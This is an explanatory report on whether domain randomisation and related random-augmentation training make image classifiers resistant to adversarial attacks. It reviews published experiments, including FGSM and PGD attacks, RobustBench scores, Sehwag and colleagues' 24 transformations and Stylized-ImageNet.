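# Does domain randomisation make image classifiers resistant to adversarial attacks?

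## Domain randomisation, adversarial attacks and the tests used

Domain randomisation is a method of training computer vision systems. Engineers randomly vary the colours, textures, lighting and backgrounds of the training images, usually in a simulator, so that the system learns to ignore them and still works on real photographs. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier, a program that assigns each image to a class such as "dog" or "lorry", gets it wrong while a person still sees the right answer. Domain randomisation makes classifiers only partly resistant to such attacks. Training on random changes of one kind makes a classifier harder to fool with changes of that kind, especially when the attacker tries only a few of them. It does very little against an attacker who calculates the most damaging change to every pixel. Adversarial training,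 which trains the classifier on calculated attacks instead of random changes, works better against such an attacker.

### From the simulator to the real world

Domain randomisation was developed to solve a problem in robotics. To train a robot's vision system to find a cup on a table, engineers need thousands of images with the cup's position marked in each. A simulator can produce these images easily and label them exactly, but simulated scenes differ from real ones in their light, surfaces and camera noise, so a network trained only on them may fail on images from a real camera. Roboticists call this difference the reality gap. One way to close it is to tune the simulator until it matches the real equipment. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) considered this slow and prone to error. They instead kept a crude renderer and varied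 its output so widely that the real world "may appear to the model as just another variation".

Their network took one webcam image and returned an object's position in three coordinates, so they tested how well it located objects rather than how well it classified them. For every training image, they randomised the number and shape of stray objects on the table (up to ten); the position and texture of all objects; the textures of the table, floor, background and robot; the number, placement and shine of the lights; and the noise added to the image. Each texture was a flat random colour, a gradient between two random colours or a checker pattern. They also moved the camera within a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box around its usual position and changed its angle by up to 0.1 radians. These settings, with their ranges and probabilities, make up the randomised distribution. A camera one metre further back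 is outside that distribution, so training never includes that view.

For the real-world test, Tobin and colleagues photographed eight geometric solids 60 times each, without controlling the room's lighting. The average error was about 1.5 cm, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot using two of the most consistent detectors picked the right object out of clutter in 38 of 40 attempts. Training did not require real photographs, even for pretraining, because with enough simulated images a network that started from random weights did nearly as well as one pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

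They also removed parts of the randomisation one at a time. With 10,000 training images, accuracy fell markedly once the scenes used fewer than 1,000 different textures. Leaving stray objects out of the training images raised the error on cluttered real scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, while the error on uncluttered scenes changed little (1.3 to 1.5 cm). The network needed to train on clutter to cope with it, and the rest of the randomisation did not make up for its absence. Leaving out the pixel noise made almost no difference.

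Recent work still uses domain randomisation, often with more realistic settings. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for robots that follow written instructions. Each time its simulator resets, it can randomly change the colour temperature, tint and intensity of every light, swap each object's surface material (from ceramic to brushed metal, for example) and generate a new texture for the table. Zhao and colleagues use only materials that the objects could plausibly have, whereas Tobin and colleagues painted objects with checker patterns.

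They tested the result on a real two-armed robot, randomising the lighting, the tabletop textures and the robot's starting pose. A control model trained on 200 simulated demonstrations reached for the correct object in 26 of 50 trials, compared with 19 of 50 for the same model trained on 200 real demonstrations, though each lifted it in only 11. When trained on 2,000 simulated demonstrations plus the 200 real ones, the model reached for the correct object in 34 trials and lifted it in 18. It is unclear how much of this improvement came from random lighting and textures, because the simulated demonstrations also included a wider range of objects and no run tested the two separately.

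Other fields have also used domain randomisation, with mixed results. *Domain-randomized deep learning for neuroimage analysis* (Hoffmann, 2025) describes networks that train on synthetic brain scans with contrasts far outside the range of real scanners, and can then handle types of scan absent from their training. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) randomised the styles, zoom and text size of web pages for models that must find a button on a screen. When they lightly fine-tuned one of these models on the altered pages, its accuracy fell on average, so domain randomisation does not guarantee an improvement even on the problem it is meant for.

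### Adversarial examples, threat models and budgets

The lamps and tables in these tests were not chosen to cause errors, but an attacker's changes are. Saying that a classifier "resists attacks" has no definite meaning without specifying which attacks. Researchers specify them with a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including the network's weights and its gradients (numbers that describe how the output responds to a small change in each input value). In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on one network and uses it against another, whose weights may be secret.

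The most common limit on the change is the L-infinity budget, written epsilon or ε, which caps how far any single pixel value may move. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. If those values are 200, 120 and 40, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 112 to 128 and blue from 32 to 48. Values must stay within the 0 to 255 range, so a value of 3 can fall only to 0. The budget is written as a fraction because software usually rescales pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and on that scale a change of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031.

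The cap limits how much each value can change, but not how many values can change. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. An attacker may therefore change all 3,072 values at once, raising or lowering each one independently. The result looks to a person like the original or a slightly grainy copy.

This budget allows a very different set of images from those that domain randomisation produces. Dimming a lamp so that a white wall drops from 250 to 220 changes the pixel values by almost four times the 8/255 limit, although nobody would mistake the wall for something else. Turning a plain table into a checkerboard exceeds the limit by far more. No setting of lamps and textures in a simulator is likely to reproduce a pattern in which 3,072 values each move a few levels up or down to exploit a network's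 weaknesses.

### How FGSM and PGD find the damaging change

Both attacks use the loss, a number that falls as the classifier gives the right class a higher probability. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step. The attacker runs the image x through the network, computes the loss for the correct class y, and works backwards to obtain the gradient g, which has one entry for every pixel value. A positive entry means that raising the value raises the loss. The attacker then keeps only the signs and moves every value by the whole budget:

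x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Suppose the gradient entries for the orange-brown pixel are +0.02, −0.5 and +0.0003. FGSM changes the pixel from (200, 120, 40) to (208, 112, 48). The blue value moves as far as the green one, although its entry is over a thousand times smaller, because the budget limits each value separately. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixel values, this would be the best possible attack within the budget. The loss would rise by ε times the sum of the absolute sizes of all the gradient entries, with thousands of tiny contributions all raising it.

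Real networks curve, so the direction that looks best at the original image may not be the best one a short way off. PGD, projected gradient descent, deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each. The attacker

1. starts at the original image, or at a random point within the budget;
2. computes the gradient at the current image and moves every value by a small step in the direction of its sign;
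3. pulls any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest edge of it (the projection);
4. repeats the second and third steps a fixed number of times.

Typical settings in the testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) are a budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and 100 iterations. With these settings, the red value of 200 could reach the edge of the budget, 208, in four steps. A fifth step in the same direction would take it to 210, and the projection would return it to 208. In the remaining 96 iterations, the attack can still reverse the direction of individual values as the gradient changes.

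Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right when each is attacked in this way. It depends on how strong the attack is, so a high score against FGSM alone is weak evidence of robustness. In a demonstration on 50 CIFAR-10 images in *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network with plain PGD and measured a robust accuracy of 58%. Two improved gradient attacks on the same images lowered it to 52%, which showed that the first figure overstated the network's robustness. For this reason, their public leaderboard, also called RobustBench, scores networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks (a black-box attack uses only the network's outputs). It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence.

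### Two training objectives

Domain randomisation and adversarial training both show a network altered images with the correct labels. They differ in how they choose the alterations. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) has a compact notation for the first. Let x stand for what matters in a scene, such as which object is present, and e for what does not, such as its texture. The renderer combines them into an image o(x, e). With θ for the network's weights and L for the loss, domain randomisation solves

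minimise over θ: the average, over x and e, of L(θ; o(x, e), y)

If the label y does not depend on e, this pushes the network towards predictions that don't depend on e either. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), a review of the robotics literature, gives a formula of the same form for robots that learn by trial and error, in which the robot maximises its average reward over randomly drawn simulators. Neither formula gives special weight to the worst draw.

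Adversarial training replaces the inner average with a maximum:

minimise over θ: the average, over x, of [ the largest L(θ; x + δ, y) for any δ whose entries are all at most ε in size ]

Here x is the image and δ is the attacker's change to it. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. Each training step uses PGD to attack a batch of images against the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images. This takes a lot of computation, since every PGD step needs about as much as an ordinary training step.

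A low average loss does not guarantee a low maximum. For example, a network might have a loss of 0.01 on 999 of 1,000 possible lighting settings, which corresponds to about 99% confidence in the right class, and a loss of 10 on the last, which corresponds to almost none. Its average loss would be 0.02, which is excellent by the standard of domain randomisation. With settings drawn at random, it would fail once in a thousand tries, but an attacker who can search the settings would use the bad one every time. Tobin and colleagues' measurements show a milder version of this without any attacker. For a partly hidden tetrahedron, the average error was 3.2 cm with a spread of 5.8 cm, so some single errors must have been much larger than the average. A low maximum does guarantee a low average, because an average cannot exceed the maximum over the same set.

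The gap between average and worst-case loss depends on the set of allowed changes. If only one lamp's brightness varies and the network's loss changes smoothly with it, a few hundred random draws will almost certainly include settings close to the worst one. Training on random draws may then come close to training on the worst case. Under the 8/255 budget, by contrast, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 levels, and random draws from so large a space almost never line up with the direction that most increases the loss.

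Comparisons of the methods therefore mix two choices: whether to train on the average or the maximum loss, and which image changes to allow. The two choices are independent. An engineer can train on random pixel noise within the 8/255 budget, and an attacker can search a simulator for the worst lighting. Training on the maximum does not guarantee protection against changes outside the permitted set. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, which is far outside the pixel budget. The ordinary network classified 74.4% of them correctly, while the three adversarially trained ones managed only 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which does improve accuracy on average across all the types of image damage in that test collection.

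### The best robust accuracies so far

Researchers usually use the RobustBench tables to compare how well classifiers resist pixel attacks. The attacks may change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its full range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes.

| Test set and budget | Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training (WideResNet-28-10) | 94.78% | 0.00% |
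| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best listed (WideResNet-94-16, 2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary training (ResNet-50) | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best listed (MIMIR Swin-L) | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The ordinary networks scored exactly 0% because the attacks succeeded on every test image that they had classified correctly. A network that scores even 10% under these conditions has gained some resistance, though it remains far from the best. Scores have risen considerably since two adversarially trained networks from 2019 reached 49.25% on CIFAR-10 and 29.22% on ImageNet, respectively, but progress on this leaderboard seems to have slowed. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, examined 186 of the leaderboard's networks in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024.

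*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) adds a filtering step to networks that have already had adversarial training. It reported higher figures, 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, which Bunzel gives as the current best. RobustBench lists the same two networks at 73.10% and 58.92%, most likely because it records the lowest accuracy any accepted attack has produced, while the higher figures match those first published in *MeanSparse*. The lower figures are the safer standard, and by that standard the records are about 74% and 60%.

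Robustness also lowers accuracy on unattacked images. The best CIFAR-10 network in the table is only about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary network beside it, but the ordinary network is smaller and older. Bunzel compared each adversarially trained network with an ordinary network of the same design, or the nearest available relative, and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

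## Training on random versions of twenty-four image transformations

The best networks on those leaderboards were trained on calculated attacks. In *Beyond Lp Norms*, Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang (2021) instead trained classifiers on photographs that software had randomly rotated, blurred, darkened or covered with fog, and then attacked the classifiers with the same kinds of change. They called the method single-step data augmentation and used no simulator, but like domain randomisation, it aims for a low average loss over settings drawn at random from chosen ranges. The training more than doubled the classifiers' accuracy under these attacks but gave no protection against small, calculated changes to the pixels.

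### The transformations and the worst-of-k attack

Eight of the 24 transformations are geometric: translation, rotation, scaling, shear, affine and piecewise-affine warps, perspective, and elastic distortion. Six add noise: fine Gaussian, Laplace and Poisson noise, impulse noise, and two coarse kinds that overwrite whole blocks of the image. Five blur the image or merge neighbouring pixels into flat patches. Two are photometric (brightness, and gamma with contrast), and three imitate weather (snow, clouds and fog). Some of these resemble the lighting changes in a simulator, but none repaints an object or replaces the background, as Tobin and colleagues did. Sehwag and colleagues kept every transformation within a fixed range, such as rotation of up to 30 degrees either way, to avoid spoiling the images.

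To attack an image, they drew 50 random settings of one transformation, ran all 50 versions through the classifier and kept the most damaging one. They counted the image as correctly classified only if the classifier got that version right. They took this method, a worst-of-k attack with k = 50, from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017). The attacker needs only the classifier's outputs, not its weights. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) shows that simple transformations still matter in practice, using them to break deployed image-moderation services with no optimisation against the target.

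The strength of the attack depends on k. If a share p of the permitted settings fools the classifier on a given image, then k independent draws include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose 2% of the settings fool the classifier. Ten random draws will include at least one of them 18% of the time, and 50 draws will 64% of the time. If only 0.1% of the settings fool it, 50 draws will include one only 5% of the time, so the image will usually pass the test.

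Both teams found that PGD works badly as an alternative to guessing. The attacker computes how the loss changes with a setting such as the angle of rotation or the density of the clouds, just as with a pixel value, and follows the gradient uphill. But when the teams plotted the loss against such a setting, it rose and fell many times, so an attack that climbs from a random starting point tends to stop at a low peak nearby.

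Engstrom and colleagues compared attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network, using rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image. The network's accuracy was 75.96% without an attack. A gradient attack of 200 steps lowered it to 63.12%, ten random guesses lowered it to 47.83%, and a grid search of 775 combinations (31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical ones) lowered it to 31.42%. Gradient attacks that change pixels have less trouble finding damaging changes, since PGD runs from different starting points usually reach similarly high losses. Engstrom and colleagues suspected that having only three settings to adjust makes it hard for a gradient attack to get past dips in the loss.

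### Gains against the same transformations

Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. At each training step, they applied a randomly chosen transformation from the 24 to each image, with random settings. Mean robust accuracy over the 24 attacks rose from 21.4% to 50.0%, and clean accuracy (on unaltered images) rose from 68.4% to 71.8%.

| Group | Transformations | Robust accuracy, no random training | Robust accuracy, trained on all 24 |
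|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 8 | 21.0% | 42.0% |
| Noise | 6 | 14.6% | 52.7% |
| Blurring | 5 | 28.8% | 57.0% |
| Photometric | 2 | 33.7% | 55.8% |
| Weather | 3 | 15.7% | 48.6% |
| All | 24 | 21.4% | 50.0% |

Sehwag and colleagues also ran experiments on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and they seem to have swapped the two datasets when listing the untrained networks' scores by group. Weighted by the number of transformations, the scores printed for ImageNet average 33.8% and those for the subset average 21.4%, but the paper gives totals of 21.4% for ImageNet and 33.2% for the subset. This table corrects for the apparent swap by using the group scores printed for the subset, and its last column adds the gains that the paper reports for each group. The correction doesn't affect the overall totals.

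They also trained separate networks on one transformation each and tested each network against that same transformation. On ImageNet, these networks gained about 31 points on average, compared with 28.6 for the single network trained on all the transformations. This means one network can learn to handle many random changes without losing much on any of them. The loss was largest for geometric transformations, where the single network gained 21.0 points and the separate networks gained 27.8.

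The comparison network had no data augmentation, although ordinary ImageNet training includes random cropping. When Engstrom and colleagues removed the random crops from their ImageNet training, clean accuracy fell from 75.96% to 70.81%, and accuracy under the grid search fell from 31.42% to 16.52%. Sehwag and colleagues' 71.8% is therefore good only in comparison with a weak baseline, and ordinary cropping might have produced part of the gain in robustness.

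The 50.0% is also an average over 24 attacks. If an attacker could choose the most effective transformation for each image, the network would score no higher than the lowest of the 24 scores. Coarse noise, clouds, fog and the affine, perspective and elastic distortions remained the most damaging after training.

### One random version or the worst of ten

Adversarial training would use the most damaging version of each image instead of a random one. Finding that version exactly takes too long, but drawing ten random versions at every step and training on the one with the highest loss approximates it. Sehwag and colleagues compared this method with training on one random version, using the ten-class subset and a smaller network, ResNet-18. Clean accuracy and accuracy against the worst-of-50 attack were about the same for both methods, but training on one random version used a sixth of the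 computation.

The two methods are closely related. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, describe a single random transformation as the most naive adversarial example, or worst-of-k with k = 1. The practical question is how much a larger k adds, and Engstrom and colleagues found that on the full ImageNet it adds a great deal. They trained networks on random rotations and shifts and tested them with the grid search:

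| Training | CIFAR-10, grid search | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.80% | 75.96% | 31.42% |
| One random version | 58.90% | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| Worst of ten random versions | 69.17% | 76.14% | 52.76% |

Training on one random version of each image gave most of the benefit on CIFAR-10 but almost none on ImageNet, where it also lowered clean accuracy by ten points. On ImageNet, training on the worst of ten random versions raised robust accuracy by 21 points without lowering clean accuracy.

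The number of classes may explain some of the disagreement. Sehwag and colleagues made their comparison on ten classes, and the gap between the two methods is smaller on CIFAR-10, which also has ten, than on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar breeds of dog or types of vehicle, so a slight change to an image can more easily switch the classifier's answer from one class to a similar one.

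The strength of the attack matters too. Engstrom and colleagues' randomly trained ImageNet network scored 50.62% against a worst-of-10 attack but only 32.90% against the grid search, so ten guesses missed many of the errors that the grid search found. Sehwag and colleagues' fifty guesses would miss fewer, but their scores are probably still too high. The choice of baseline also explains part of the disagreement. The closest match to Sehwag and colleagues' baseline is Engstrom and colleagues' network without random crops. It scored 16.52% under the grid search, and training on one random version doubled that to 32.90%.

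Even a grid search can miss a bad angle between two grid points. A certified defence avoids this by proving that the classifier's answer stays correct for every setting in a range. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) achieved a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for any rotation within 30 degrees. Engstrom and colleagues' worst-of-ten network scored 61.06% when they searched 31 angles without shifts, but that figure is not a guarantee. The two figures come from different networks, so the difference between them doesn't measure how many failures the search missed.

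Simple searches still find failures in more recent networks. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested vision transformers, which process an image as a set of small patches. It reports that the most damaging of 169 shifts, none longer than six pixels in either direction, cut the accuracy of two standard models by 25% and 14% in relative terms. Versions redesigned to give nearly the same output wherever the object appears in the image lost 2% or less. For a change as simple as a shift, engineers can therefore build resistance into the network instead of relying on random training.

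### How far the protection spreads

An attacker can use a transformation that the network has not trained on. To see how far protection carries over, Sehwag and colleagues attacked each of their single-transformation networks with all the other transformations. The table gives the average change in robust accuracy on ImageNet, in percentage points, compared with the network without random training. Figures for attacks from the same group exclude the transformation used in training.

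| Trained on one transformation from | Attack: geometric | Attack: noise | Attack: blurring | Attack: photometric | Attack: weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | +10 | +2 | +4 | −2 | 0 |
| Noise | 0 | +6 | +3 | −4 | 0 |
| Blurring | −1 | +3 | +8 | −6 | 0 |
| Photometric | 0 | 0 | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| Weather | −2 | +2 | −1 | −3 | +9 |

A network trained on one transformation gained 6 to 20 points against other transformations in the same group. Against transformations in other groups, the average change was only −0.25 points. The largest gain, in the photometric group, is the least surprising. That group has just two transformations, and a network that has learned to handle changes in brightness has learned much of what it needs to handle changes in contrast.

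Training on geometry, noise, blur or weather transformations made the network slightly easier to fool with changes to brightness and contrast. Protection spread further on the ten-class subset, with gains of 8 to 56 points against transformations from the same group as those used in training and an average of 2.3 points against those from other groups. The largest gain between groups on this subset was 12 points against blurring after geometric training, possibly because rotating or stretching a picture requires interpolating between pixels, which blurs it slightly.

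To protect a model against a particular change, engineers generally have to include that change, or a similar one, in the randomised distribution, as Tobin and colleagues found with clutter.

It isn't always obvious which transformations are close relatives. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) overlaid photographs with semi-transparent patterns of coloured shapes, modelled on those in image captchas. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks for three epochs (passes through the training set), with the patterns on half of the images. The networks then resisted patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not new colours. A scheme like Sehwag and colleagues' would put all of these patterns in one group, yet the training protected against only some of them.

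Conversely, Engstrom and colleagues found that networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, which make small changes to pixels, were little or no better than ordinary networks at resisting rotations and shifts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the grid search was 6.02% for the adversarially trained network and 2.80% for an ordinary one. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figures were 1.20% and 26.02%, respectively. When a single attack combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each alone.

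### Small calculated changes to every pixel

Training on all 24 of Sehwag and colleagues' transformations gave no protection against small pixel changes, even though six of the transformations add noise. On the ten-class subset, a ResNet-18 trained on all the physical transformations had a robust accuracy of 0% against L-infinity changes of 2/255, which is a quarter of the usual budget for CIFAR-10 and half of the one for ImageNet. A weak attack could have inflated their other scores, but not this one, because it is already zero.

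A network can do well against the noise attacks and still fail here, because a worst-of-50 attack tries only 50 random noise patterns. Like random draws from the 8/255 budget, these almost never come close to the damaging pattern an attacker can calculate from the gradients.

When Sehwag and colleagues added L-infinity changes to the training mix, accuracy against pixel attacks rose to 64%, and robustness to the physical transformations fell by only 1 to 5%. The main text doesn't name the attack used to measure the 64%, so a stronger attack might lower that figure. Later work shows that random pixel changes do not have this effect, so the added changes were probably calculated rather than random.

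The clearest evidence comes from *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which compared training methods on CIFAR-10 using the same ResNet-18 design. One network was trained on images with random noise drawn uniformly from an L-infinity budget of 0.03 (about 8/255), with one noise pattern per image. Another was given PGD adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the network trained on noise scored 0.0% and the adversarially trained one scored 46.34%. The first network failed even though its noise was drawn from the same set of changes that the attacker could use, so the 0% in Sehwag and colleagues' experiment was not simply a result of leaving pixel changes out of the randomised distribution.

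Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that resembles worst-of-k training. It draws several random noise patterns for each image and trains mainly on those with the highest loss. The resulting network seemed fairly robust against PGD with 20 steps, with 33.45% accuracy, but Carlini–Wagner, another gradient attack, reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. Choosing the worst of a few random samples worked well for rotations but only appeared to protect against pixel attacks. Each epoch also took twice as long as in PGD training.

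Training on random noise made the network more resistant to random noise. Of the images each network classified correctly without noise, the noise-trained network still classified 99.12% correctly under random noise at the training budget, compared with 97.64% for an ordinary network. The adversarially trained network scored 99.63% on the same test, and at four times the budget it scored 94.85%, compared with 70.48% for the noise-trained network. However, its accuracy on clean images was lower, at 83.83% compared with 94.17%. The noise-trained network would therefore classify more images correctly overall under mild random noise with no attacker.

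No direct repeat of the 24-transformation experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, Yoo and Yoon (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on the full ImageNet with each of five methods that randomly alter training images. One of them, RandAugment, applies randomly chosen geometric and colour changes, much as Sehwag and colleagues did. The attack was PGD with a budget of 2/255 and only two steps, which is very weak by current standards. It still caused an error rate of 99.70% without any of the methods and between 99.62% and 99.92% with them, so the best method reduced the number of errors by fewer than one per thousand images.

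Yoo and Yoon found some benefit against pixel attacks with an L2 budget, which limits the overall size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) instead of capping the change to each value. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, PixMix, which blends other pictures into the training images, raised robust accuracy from 22.3% to 34.8%. Two of the other methods lowered it to about 9%. None of the five methods helped on CIFAR-10 when the attack used the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255.

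They also combined random changes with adversarial training, but used FGSM, a weaker attack than PGD. Adding AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered copies of an image, cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 images damaged by noise, blur and weather from 24.12% to 15.39%, but it also lowered robust accuracy under the 8/255 attack from 5.45% to 1.60%. The small loss that Sehwag and colleagues found when they mixed the two kinds of training may therefore not apply to every combination.

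## ImageNet networks trained on altered textures and styles

Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, is the closest photographic equivalent to a simulator's random textures. Networks trained on a mixture of repainted and original photographs cope better with noise, most kinds of blur and bad weather, but gain little resistance to adversarial attacks. Networks trained only on the repainted photographs resist attacks no better than ordinary networks, and sometimes less well. Other kinds of random training help more, especially those that add noise, but the evidence comes from tests that allow the attacker only very small changes.

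### How Stylized-ImageNet is made

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, 2018) designed the dataset after finding that ordinary ImageNet networks recognise objects mostly by their texture. They made 1,280 test pictures, nearly all of which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Shape bias is the percentage of answers that match the shape, out of those that match either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

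The shape bias excludes every picture for which the network names neither the shape's object nor the texture's. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, ran six networks on the 1,200 pictures whose shape and texture conflict. Between 323 and 531 of the pictures were excluded, depending on the network.

To make texture useless as a clue, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph with a fast style-transfer method called AdaIN (adaptive instance normalisation). A network first converts the photograph into feature maps, which are grids of numbers that each record where some visual pattern appears. The mean and standard deviation of each map capture much of the picture's style, so AdaIN replaces them with the painting's:

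new value = σₚ · (value − μ) / σ + μₚ

Here μ and σ are the map's mean and standard deviation for the photograph, and μₚ and σₚ are those for the painting. If μ = 2, σ = 1, μₚ = 10 and σₚ = 3, a value of 4 is two standard deviations above the photograph's mean, so it becomes 16, which is two standard deviations above the painting's mean. The high points of the map stay where they were, which preserves the object's outline, while the colours and brushwork come from the painting. A second network then turns the maps back into an image.

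The software repainted each photograph in the style of a painting picked at random from a collection of 79,434. Each photograph kept its original label. Tobin and colleagues followed the same principle when they covered simulated objects with random checks and gradients. However, style transfer repaints the whole picture at once. Geirhos and colleagues also repainted each photograph only once, so their network saw the same version in every epoch, whereas a simulator can give an object a new texture each time.

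The repainting removed most of the useful texture. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which are too small to show an object's overall shape. When it was trained and tested on ordinary photographs, its five best guesses included the right class 70.0% of the time. When it was trained and tested on the repainted ones, the figure was 10.0%, compared with 79.0% for a full ResNet-50.

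### Resistance to noise and blur

Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether this made the network more reliable on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. The usual score is a network's error rate as a percentage of that of AlexNet, an older network, so lower is better.

| Training images | Accuracy on undamaged photographs | Error with Gaussian noise | Error with defocus blur | Mean error, 15 kinds of damage |
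|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 79.8 | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised only | 60.18% | 71.2 | 88.8 | 77.3 |
| Stylised and ordinary | 74.59% | 66.2 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.72% | 75.9 | 71.7 | 73.8 |

Training on the mixture beat ordinary training on 13 of the 15 kinds of damage, all except zoom blur and brightness. None of the 15 was deliberately included in the training. Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to shape, because noise, rain and snow easily spoil a texture but leave an object's outline fairly stable.

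Their own figures only partly fit this explanation. The network trained only on stylised images had a strong shape bias of 81%, yet its mean error was slightly higher than the ordinary network's. It handled noise better and blur much worse, possibly because the paintings are full of sharp edges and fine detail. Its lower accuracy on undamaged photographs also accounts for some of its mean error.

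### Varied styles or a preference for shape

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two possible causes by teaching shape in another way. They converted photographs into edge maps, which are white outlines on black with no texture, and trained a ResNet-18 on these before adding ordinary photographs. They also repainted the edge maps in random styles and blended the results with the original photographs. The experiments used 20 ImageNet classes, and all the networks classified about 87% of undamaged photographs correctly.

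| Images added to ordinary photographs | Answers matching shape, of 100 | Answers matching texture, of 100 | Mean accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.69% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.64% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.01% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.81% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 78.96% |

Training on edge maps made the network rely on shape more than training on stylised photographs did, but it slightly lowered accuracy on damaged images. The blended images gave the best accuracy with only a modest preference for shape. Every network trained on random styles did better than the two trained without them. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that the variety of styles produces the resistance to damage and that shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as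 styles taken from paintings.

Training on edge maps may teach a poor kind of shape recognition. Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) avoided this possible problem in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* by training a separate ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 ordinary augmentations, such as rotation, darkening and blur. As shape bias rose across these networks, accuracy on sketches, silhouettes and repainted pictures usually rose too, but accuracy on noisy and otherwise degraded pictures fell. Geirhos and colleagues' explanation predicts that accuracy on noisy pictures should rise with shape bias.

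Neither study attacked its networks, but the cause of the benefit matters for attacks too. If a preference for shape made networks reliable in general, it might also protect them against small pixel changes, which leave shapes intact. If the benefit comes from the variety of the training images, it is more likely to extend only to variation similar to what those images contain, as it did with Sehwag and colleagues' transformations.

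### One pattern for every photograph

Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, attacked Geirhos and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks with universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is one fixed pixel pattern that fools a classifier on most images it is added to. The attacker looks for the pattern δ that gives

the largest total, over all images x, of L(x + δ, y), with no entry of δ larger than ε

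This attack is PGD with one pattern shared by all the photographs. At each step, the attacker takes a batch of photographs, adds the current pattern to all of them, averages the gradients and adjusts the pattern to raise the loss. The attacker can then add the finished pattern to new photographs without further calculation.

Co and colleagues made the patterns from the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and tested them on the same photographs, so the patterns might do slightly less damage to new ones. With a budget of 10/255, they found these accuracies:

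| Training images | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under the worst pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.13% | 7.50% |
| Stylised only | 60.18% | 7.65% |
| Stylised and ordinary | 74.59% | 8.33% |

The differences are too small to matter. An attacker who calculates a separate change for each photograph has more freedom than one who must use the same pattern on all of them, so the best attack using separate changes would leave accuracy no higher than these figures, and probably much lower. Random styles therefore gave almost no protection against an attacker with full access to the network.

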